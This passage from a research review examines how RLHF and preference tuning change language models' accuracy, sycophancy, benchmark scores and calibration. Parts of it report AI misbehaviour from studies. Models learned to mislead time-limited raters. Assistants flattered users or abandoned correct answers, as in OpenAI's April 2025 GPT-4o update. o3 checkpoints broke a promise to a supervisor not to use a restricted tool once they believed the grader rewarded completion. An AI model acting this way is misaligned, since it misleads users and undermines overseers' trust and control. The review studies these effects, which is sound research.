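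Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. Both models had 7 billion parameters and were already modest when the study appeared. Raters worked under time limits, whereas the people who produced the QuALITY answer key could take as long as they liked, and the study did not test whether more time would have removed the effect. Approval in this study is also not a win rate, because raters judged one output at a time for correctness, while an Arena voter chooses between two answers on any grounds.

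The programming run also used a hand-written rule as its reward, so it was an imitation of RLHF. Every correct program passes the two easiest tests, so the covariance rule predicts some gain in accuracy on the training problems. The gain on new problems was tiny, which suggests the model had mainly learned to write programs that pass easy tests and fail harder ones.

### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found a more serious problem in the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received the passage cut to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

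Under these conditions, the reward could depend on how plausible an argument sounded but hardly on whether it was right, and the model could rarely do better than guessing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The released SFT model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

They then fixed the setup for the Arena-style reward. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before choosing. Accuracy now rose along with reward, reaching 70% to 72% from a starting point that the critique gives as 49% in one place and 36% in another.

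The original researchers stand by their claim. They described the flawed reward models as an intrinsic part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long text either, and said that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software. An appendix to their paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* objects that the paper never discusses this choice. The defence is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the model being trained, because a developer who wants an assistant to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text.

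The critique is also limited. It covers only one of the three experiments, includes no human raters, and changed the model and the prompts as well as the passages in its repaired version. To separate these changes, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened passages and kept everything else. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, which they take as a sign that the original result is fragile. But Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed nearly constant. Flat accuracy is compatible with that finding, and only new human judgments could show whether the wrong answers had become more convincing.

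The programming result is less affected. The original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but most problems fit within these limits. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training.

The two studies of the reading task are fairly consistent. A model learns to persuade when neither it nor its reward model can check the facts during training. The same kind of preference reward raised accuracy by at least 20 points when both had access to the text. The original numbers are therefore a poor estimate of what RLHF does in general, but they remain relevant to tasks where neither the model nor its grader can see the evidence.

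### Confident answers and flawed answers

Earlier studies had found the weakness in human judgment that such training could exploit. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the outputs' overall quality from 1 to 5. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, and factual errors had a much smaller one. That gap may exaggerate how little people care about factual errors, because the crowdworkers agreed least about those errors, and unreliable labels shrink a regression weight.

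Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or with authority, and marked a sample of the outputs themselves as a stand-in for experts. Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. (Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

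Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so a reward learned from such scores would probably be higher for assertive answers. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with extensive RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the models also differed in many ways besides RLHF.

Many of these errors were subtle, but crowdworkers also tolerate obvious ones. For *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, some with deliberate mistakes. They edited the answers by hand where the mistakes were missing. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers, better-educated raters and two language models then compared the answers in pairs. Wu and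 Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, some of which are shown below.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Expert raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
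| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

By the Elo formula, crowdworkers would prefer the correct long answer to the one with several major errors, such as advice to live on coffee, only 59% of the time. They would prefer it to an equally correct answer of half the length 67% of the time. Being shorter therefore lowered an answer's rating more than containing several major errors did.

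Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers that are short or have bad grammar. This fits the crowdworkers' ratings well, but the expert raters put answers with major errors below both. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the subjects, so the difference probably reflects care more than expertise. The experts' ratings are less precise because they judged only 200 pairs. GPT-4 penalised major errors heavily but, like the LLM judges in other studies, penalised minor errors in long answers only lightly.

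Asking for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language improved GPT-4's judgments of factual accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgments. A better rating form alone may therefore not fix preference data from people who don't check facts.

### Agreement with the user

An assistant can also win approval by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Standard benchmarks rarely detect this, because their questions seldom include the user's opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) added users' opinions to questions with known answers and tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on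 98% of questions.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though no feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

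As the researchers optimised answers more strongly against Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on such preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also used the reward model to select the best of several answers, with and without a prompt asking for the truth. The answers selected without the prompt were less truthful, so the reward model scored some sycophantic answers higher than more truthful ones.

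Agreement is often the right response, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify users' claims by validity and rate how much each answer agreed with them. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

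Much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. A small average preference can still have a large effect after strong optimisation, so we can't infer from these gaps alone how much sycophancy RLHF adds.

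*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that because it tested three open model families after each training stage. One of its tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushes back. The table gives this rate in percent.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
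|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

The base models gave in most often, and preference tuning made two of the three models less likely to give in. The other two tests measured agreement with users' opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. Across all three tests and models, preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase was in Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%. In Olmo 3, RLVR raised the same measure by 11.7 points, much more than DPO did.

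This weakens the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out RLHF in the strict sense as a cause. All three model families used DPO or a related method, and Olmo 3's preference pairs didn't come from human choices. Much of the SFT data came from other companies' models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may already have influenced the models during SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. The results also depend on the test, since preference tuning made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to agree with users' opinions.

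### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the model passed review.

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

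Most of the evidence before release favoured the new version. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The review included no evaluation designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

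Neither the benchmarks nor the A/B tests of user preference exposed the fault. An assistant can endorse a user's bad plan and still solve equations as well as before, so benchmark scores need not change. The A/B tests recorded approval from the people the model was flattering. In this account, OpenAI published no scores and reported no separate tests of each change after the failure, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its review and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

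### Models that side with their grader

In the cases above, training could have reinforced persuasive or agreeable habits without the model having any idea of what a grader wants. A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so it was not ordinary RLHF.

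The method gives two copies of one model opposite beliefs and compares their behaviour. One copy trains on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents in which the automated grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both then attempt a programming task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and can finish only by breaking the promise.

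An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In tests with harmless choices of coding style, the models also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

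The invented documents may have affected more than beliefs about the grader. Both sets lowered the early version's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point, so Højmark and colleagues suspect that both made honesty more prominent in general. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the set about a grader that rewards completion changed little, and the other set produced almost the whole gap between the two.

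The experiment used no human raters and doesn't establish that RLHF has the same effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation. If so, it could adapt more quickly to its raters' blind spots, such as their trust in confident answers, than a model that has only learned habits that happened to earn approval.

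## How prompts, answer formats and scoring rules change the result

A benchmark score depends on a model's knowledge, how the evaluator asks the question, and which replies the grader accepts. Preference tuning changes how a model replies, so it can raise or lower a score without changing the model's knowledge. In recent comparisons of base and tuned models, changing the prompt or grader sometimes shifted the gap between their scores by 10 to 30 points, more than most of the gains and losses researchers have attributed to RLHF.

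### One question, several scores

Suppose a test asks for the usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult and offers four options: (A) 1 g, (B) 4 g, (C) 10 g and (D) 20 g. A model that has learned the answer is 4 g may or may not get the mark, depending on the scoring rule.

| What the model produces | Scoring rule | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Its highest probability on "B" | Take the most probable option | 1 |
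| "4 grams" | Exact match with "4 g" | 0 |
| "The answer is B." | Find the letter after "the answer is" | 1 |
| "No more than 4 g in 24 hours" | Take the last number in the reply | 0 |
| "Please ask a pharmacist." | Count a refusal as an error | 0 |

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options is the least demanding way to test it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested OLMo 7B at different points in its pretraining. On analogies, the model's scores improved earlier when it chose between given answers than when it had to produce one. A model can therefore score low on written answers even when it has knowledge that an easier test would detect.

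Scoring by option probabilities has drawbacks too. It gives the model no chance to reason before it answers, and it doesn't show what a user would read. Companies also often withhold the probabilities. For closed models, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) repeats each question many times and uses the frequency of each answer instead.

A benchmark score depends on answer format as well as accuracy. Let $f$ be the share of replies from which the grader can extract an answer, and $a$ the accuracy of those answers. If all other replies score zero, the benchmark score is $f \times a$. A model with $a = 0.8$ scores 48% when $f = 0.6$ and 72% when $f = 0.9$, so training could add 24 points just by teaching the model where to put its answer. Training could also lower the score by the same amount if it teaches the model to write conversational sentences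 when the grader accepts only a letter.

### Base models ahead on school mathematics

Base models beat their tuned versions by wide margins in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026). The study compares eight pairs of models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right (pass@20). The GSM8K tests used one prompt with no worked examples and another with eight, and both asked for step-by-step reasoning.

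| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
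| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base model outscored its tuned version in seven of the eight pairs, and the tuned models scored 20 points lower on average. With eight examples, the tuned models scored half a point higher on average. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on particular prompts and that base models already reason without examples.

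The scores without examples are hard to believe as measures of ability. The tuned Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. The five largest tuned models all scored between 58% and 70%, although each solved more than 91% of the same problems when the prompt contained examples. Something about the test without examples probably lowered their scores.

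One likely cause is that the two groups did not get equally varied attempts. For the base models, the researchers used a method that takes the 20 most probable first tokens and continues from each one, so every attempt begins differently. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature $T$ changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

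At $T = 0.05$ the exponent is 20, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about a million times as probable, and the 20 attempts are often nearly identical. This can greatly lower pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, that chance is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or 99%, when the attempts are independent, but only 20% when they are all copies of the first.

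The base models could also answer in any form, because a small language model extracted the first final answer from each output. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired malformed replies where it could. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use the same sampling method for both groups and leave that to future work. They also say their comparison can't identify which part of instruction tuning caused the differences.

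Their results on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, may also contain a copying error. The base models led in six of the eight pairs when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples. But the base versions of SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3 3B have the same scores, to two decimal places, in six of the seven question categories. That is unlikely to be chance, since the models come from different developers. Every base model also has identical scores under two different prompts. The base-model leads in the SmolLM3 and Llama 3 pairs, 23 and 33 points, therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

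### Two graders for the same answers

Munjal and colleagues also used two programs to grade answers to Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the standard grader, the tuned Qwen3 14B scored 78.0% and its base version 88.8%. With Math-Verify, they scored 84.4% and 85.2%, which reduced the tuned model's deficit from 10.8 points to 0.8, or four problems. For Qwen3 8B, the deficit shrank from 12.4 points to zero. The tuned Kimi K2 led its base version slightly with the standard grader and trailed it by the same amount with Math-Verify.

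Neither grader is reliable enough to settle the matter. In examples the researchers checked by hand, Math-Verify rejected a correct fraction because the model had used a different typesetting command for it, and both graders rejected the answer "C" when the key had the letter in brackets with special formatting. Small models were less affected by the choice of grader. The tuned Llama 3 3B led its base version by 38 points under one grader and 31 under the other, so changing the grader can't explain that gain.

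The paper's evidence that tuned models generalise badly is also weaker under a different grader. Math-Perturb Hard alters Math-500 problems so that the familiar method no longer works. Under the standard grader, the tuned Qwen3 14B fell from 78.0% on the originals to 39.8% on the altered problems. Under Math-Verify, it fell from 84.4% to 68.1%, a drop less than half as large. The paper gives no scores for base models on the altered problems, so it doesn't show whether tuning made the drop worse.

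### A missing label

The result can reverse when evaluators give a base model no help with the format. In *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), models read a news claim and some evidence, then label the claim real, fake or ambiguous. The first edition has 4,392 claims from November 2025. A reply counts only if it contains the label in double square brackets, and most models could write at most 128 tokens. The scores below are averages of accuracy and F1 over several versions of the task.

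| Model | Version or setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Base | 53.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Hybrid, an earlier tuned version | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Instruct, a later tuned version | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 tokens | 26.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 tokens | 72.1 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the Llama base model's score mainly to replies with no readable label, and the results support this explanation. On the version with the most evidence, the model's accuracy was 3.1%, while guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%. If the labels it did produce were no better than guesses, about 90% of its replies must have had no readable label.

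They also conclude that the knowledge was in the base model and that tuning made it accessible. Their experiment can't establish that, because a score near zero shows almost nothing about what the model knows. Better tests would be to compare the probabilities the base model gives to the three labels, or to show it a few labelled claims first.

Other base models failed differently. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracies exactly match those of a model that answers "real" to every claim, and "real" was the first label in the prompt. Its replies were readable but did not reflect the evidence, so a more lenient grader would not have raised its score.

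A tuned model can fail a format test too. The hybrid Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 1.3, more than 50 points below its base version, probably because the prompt didn't match the model's template. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b gained 46 points when Xu and colleagues raised the token limit, because the lower limit had cut off its output before it gave a label. The reported high of 61.1 for Qwen3 8B Base may belong to another model, because that row of results is identical to one given elsewhere in the paper for Qwen3 4B Instruct.

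The base models' lead in Munjal and colleagues' study is compatible with their collapse on LiveFact. Munjal and colleagues used a second model to search each base model's output for an answer, while LiveFact required the base model to supply the exact label itself.

### Refusals scored as errors

Safety training can lower accuracy by making a model decline questions it could answer. Xu and colleagues looked for this in GPT-5.2's responses to 1,390 fake claims, each with enough evidence to refute it. The model called 83.2% of them fake. It called 147 ambiguous and three real, and returned nothing for 83 (6.0%). Xu and colleagues interpret the empty outputs as safety refusals triggered by words about wars and political leaders. An empty output could also come from a technical fault, and the paper doesn't describe a check for that.

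Excluding the empty outputs raises the model's accuracy on these claims from 83.2% to 88.5%. The lower figure is more useful to someone who needs an answer to every claim, while the higher one comes closer to measuring the model's ability to judge them. But excluding refusals can also overstate a model's ability. A model that answered only the 50 easiest of 100 questions and got 48 right would score 96%.

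It is safest to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately when comparing a model before and after RLHF. A five-point drop in accuracy could mean that the model now gives five more wrong answers per hundred questions, or that it declines five it used to get right. Both are worse for the user, but only the wrong answers would suggest that the model's knowledge or reasoning had got worse.

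### A collapse created by strict matching

In a single training run, Yuan's DPO experiment on company filings badly damaged performance on one task and barely affected another, but exact matching would have made both look damaged. The task that held up was to extract a company's ticker symbol, a section of the filing and a date. About halfway through training, the model often wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Its accuracy at that point averaged 61.6% under exact matching, but the same outputs scored 98.8% when the program compared only the section's number and letter.

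Before the main runs, Yuan settled on the more lenient rule and a standard for calling an ability preserved. The standard required the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie within five points of zero, since a test that is too small can miss a real loss and show no statistically significant change. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight runs.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | 90% interval |
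|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 |
| Routing a query to a category | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 |

Extraction met the standard. Tool calls (structured commands to other software) narrowly failed because a second interval, which allowed for differences between test items, reached −5.3. Most of the lost tool calls had the right tool but the wrong company.

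More lenient scoring would not eliminate the drop in routing accuracy. By the end of training, 25.8% of replies gave a valid but wrong category and 10.6% broke the format, mostly with invented category names. Counting every format break as correct would put accuracy at 74.2%, still almost 20 points below the starting level.

Separating the two kinds of error also shows that the model was choosing the wrong category more and more often, even as its routing accuracy recovered. Accuracy fell to 58.7% about halfway through training, then rose to 63.6% only because format breaks dropped from 19.6% of replies to 10.6%.

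Yuan used one small model and synthetic preferences, trained only 0.034% of the model's weights, and tested each task on 160 questions. At least half of the extraction questions shared a company and filing section with the preference data, so familiar content may have helped preserve performance on that task. The result is good evidence that grading errors can create the appearance of a loss and that a real loss can remain after the grader is fixed, but it gives little indication of how large either would be after ordinary RLHF.

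### Giving every model the same practice

One way to remove differences in format is to train every model on the task before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They use "training on the test task" to mean training that resembles the test, such as practice with multiple-choice questions, but not training on the test's own questions.

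They began with 56 base models and compared those from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports had started to mention such practices. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted accuracy $A$ to

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

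Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, or about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

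Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, which created gaps of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving all of them the same training then removed the gaps. In the second, they rewrote questions from two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, to list lettered options. Newer models had a large advantage in this format, but no clear advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of full answers to the same questions. Leaked answers wouldn't easily explain a lead that depends on how the question is laid out.

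Preference tuning gives a model similar practice, so a tuned model's lead over its base version could come from that practice. The paper reports that its findings extend to 36 instruction and chat models, though it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Giving models equal practice can also hide a real difference in ability. Six hundred thousand mathematics examples could teach a weaker model some mathematics as well as the answer format, so models that reach the same score may have started with different abilities. This objection is weaker for MMLU because, according to Wang and Heckel (2026) in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, the practice questions came from other tests and mostly concerned reading comprehension.

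To reduce the training data needed, Wang and Heckel first applied reinforcement learning to a single question with a known answer, to teach the model the expected form. The model then trained on the test questions without the answer key, and was rewarded whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half of Math-500 and tested them on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. With ordinary fine-tuning, however, the choice of training data alone changed one model's Math-500 score by more than 16 points.

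They applied their method to Qwen2.5-Math 7B and to versions of it that others had trained with SFT or RLVR. In their developers' published results, these versions led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after every model had the same practice. Versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent advantage, so the method doesn't simply bring all models to the same level.

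The 27 points come from different developers' evaluations, so part of that gap may reflect how each team ran its tests. The practice also does more than familiarize a model with the task, because rewarding the majority answer makes the model give its most common answer more often. That could be much of what RLVR had done for the tuned versions. If so, the base model caught up because it had received a low-compute substitute for the same training. The study includes no models trained with RLHF alone, so its result applies to preference tuning only by analogy.

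### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

Prompting can make the comparison between base and tuned models fairer without changing any weights. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, which puts a system prompt and as few as three fixed example exchanges, chosen largely for style, before every request to a base model. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B were rated above the versions their developers had tuned with SFT, or with SFT and RLHF.

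A later study, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found smaller benefits. On MT-Bench, URIAL still did worse than instruction tuning, and the gap was larger for stronger base models. Adding more high-quality examples narrowed the gap. The sampling settings were also crucial, which is another reason to distrust comparisons that use different settings for base and tuned models.

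These two studies address the preference half of the question. If three examples of good style can get a base model much of the approval a tuned model receives, then much of the approval gained in training must come from behaviour the base model could already produce. The studies don't show that such a prompt would raise accuracy, since an example of a warm, well-organised reply doesn't show a model how to do algebra.

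### The same step-by-step prompt for every model

If RLHF raises benchmark scores mainly by getting models to reason in writing, a prompt that makes every model do so should remove the gain. Some results fit this prediction. Anthropic's large RLHF models no longer outscored models without RLHF once both were given worked examples, and GPT-4's average exam score was the same before and after post-training when the prompt included written explanations. In Munjal and colleagues' study, including eight worked solutions in the prompt reduced the average gap on GSM8K to half a point.

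The last result is weaker evidence than it seems. With 20 attempts per problem, six of the eight base models solved more than 92% of GSM8K, which left little room for a tuned model to do better. The base models had also been ahead before the examples closed the gap, so tuning had produced no overall gain for the examples to remove.

It also matters which model the examples help. Let $B_0$ and $T_0$ be the base and tuned models' scores without examples, and $B_1$ and $T_1$ their scores with them. The tuned model's lead then shrinks by

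$$(T_0 - B_0) - (T_1 - B_1) = (B_1 - B_0) - (T_1 - T_0),$$

which is the base model's improvement minus the tuned model's. For Kimi K2, the examples lowered the base score by 1 point and raised the tuned score by 28, so the tuned model's "lead" went from −31 to −2. At Anthropic the examples had mainly helped the plain models. Identical prompts can thus be far from equal help, because each model starts with a different idea of what the evaluator wants.

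Giving both models the same prompt doesn't always remove the gain either. The tuned Llama 3 3B led its base version by 5 points without examples and by 7 with them. That model had been through several stages of training, but Ivison and colleagues' experiments isolate the preference stage more closely. In their work, PPO on GSM8K prompts produced a 16-point gain even though every test prompt contained the same eight worked solutions. The SFT model had already been shown how to write out its reasoning, so at least part of that gain probably came from better or more consistent solutions.

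## Calibration, diversity and repeated sampling

Preference tuning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. This can raise its benchmark score without adding knowledge, because the model gives its best answer more consistently, but it can also make the model overconfident and its answers less varied. How much the score rises depends partly on whether evaluators take the model's most probable answer or sample one at random.

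### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and on multiple-choice questions they counted only the most probable option.

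Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, and its confidence exactly matches its accuracy. Training then raises every probability to the power 2.5 and rescales each pair to add up to one.

| Questions | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier ones | 45 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| 50 harder ones | 30 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.115 |

The new expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.096 + 0.5 × 0.134 = 0.115. But the most probable option doesn't change on any question, so accuracy stays at 75%.

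A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that guesses between two options and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of about zero. Many studies therefore also report AUC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to an option's letter, by sampling many replies and counting how often the same answer appears, or by asking the model to state its confidence in words. The results can differ. For example, a model could give "B" a probability of 0.55 and then write that it is certain.

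### Option probabilities

In 2023, OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, using the probabilities the model gave to answer choices A to D. Before post-training, these probabilities generally matched the share of correct answers. Afterwards they matched much less closely, though GPT-4's average exam score had barely changed. The exams and the plots used different questions, and post-training included more than RLHF, but the results suggest that confidence can change a lot while accuracy does not.

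Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models a year earlier. Large models without RLHF were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed lettered options, while the RLHF versions looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Accuracy stayed the same because temperature doesn't change which option the model ranks highest.

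The formula for the best solution under the KL penalty shows when such a repair would be exact. If an option's reward equals the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, plus a constant, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\lambda},$$

and a temperature of $1+\lambda$ restores the original probabilities. In that case, RLHF has only made the probable options more probable. The repair in Anthropic's models was approximate, so this can be only a rough description of what RLHF did to them. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

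RLHF doesn't always harm this kind of calibration. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) applied PPO to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and to an SFT version of it. They also tested their own method, SuperHF, in which the model writes a batch of answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that answer with a next-token loss and a KL penalty. The table gives the mean squared distance between each model's calibration curve on MMLU and perfect calibration, which is a different measure from ECE.

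| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA after SFT | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

Under RLHF, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy (after taking square roots) fell from 15 to 13 points for plain LLaMA and rose from 9 to 10 points for the SFT version. The improvement for plain LLaMA is weak evidence that RLHF can help calibration, because that run did not significantly increase the reward, while the SFT run did.

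SuperHF improved calibration from both starting points, so training on a preference reward does not necessarily harm it. Mukobi and colleagues suspect that the ordinary next-token loss is the reason. Average benchmark scores did not differ significantly between these models, so calibration again changed without a clear change in accuracy.

### Confidence from repeated answers

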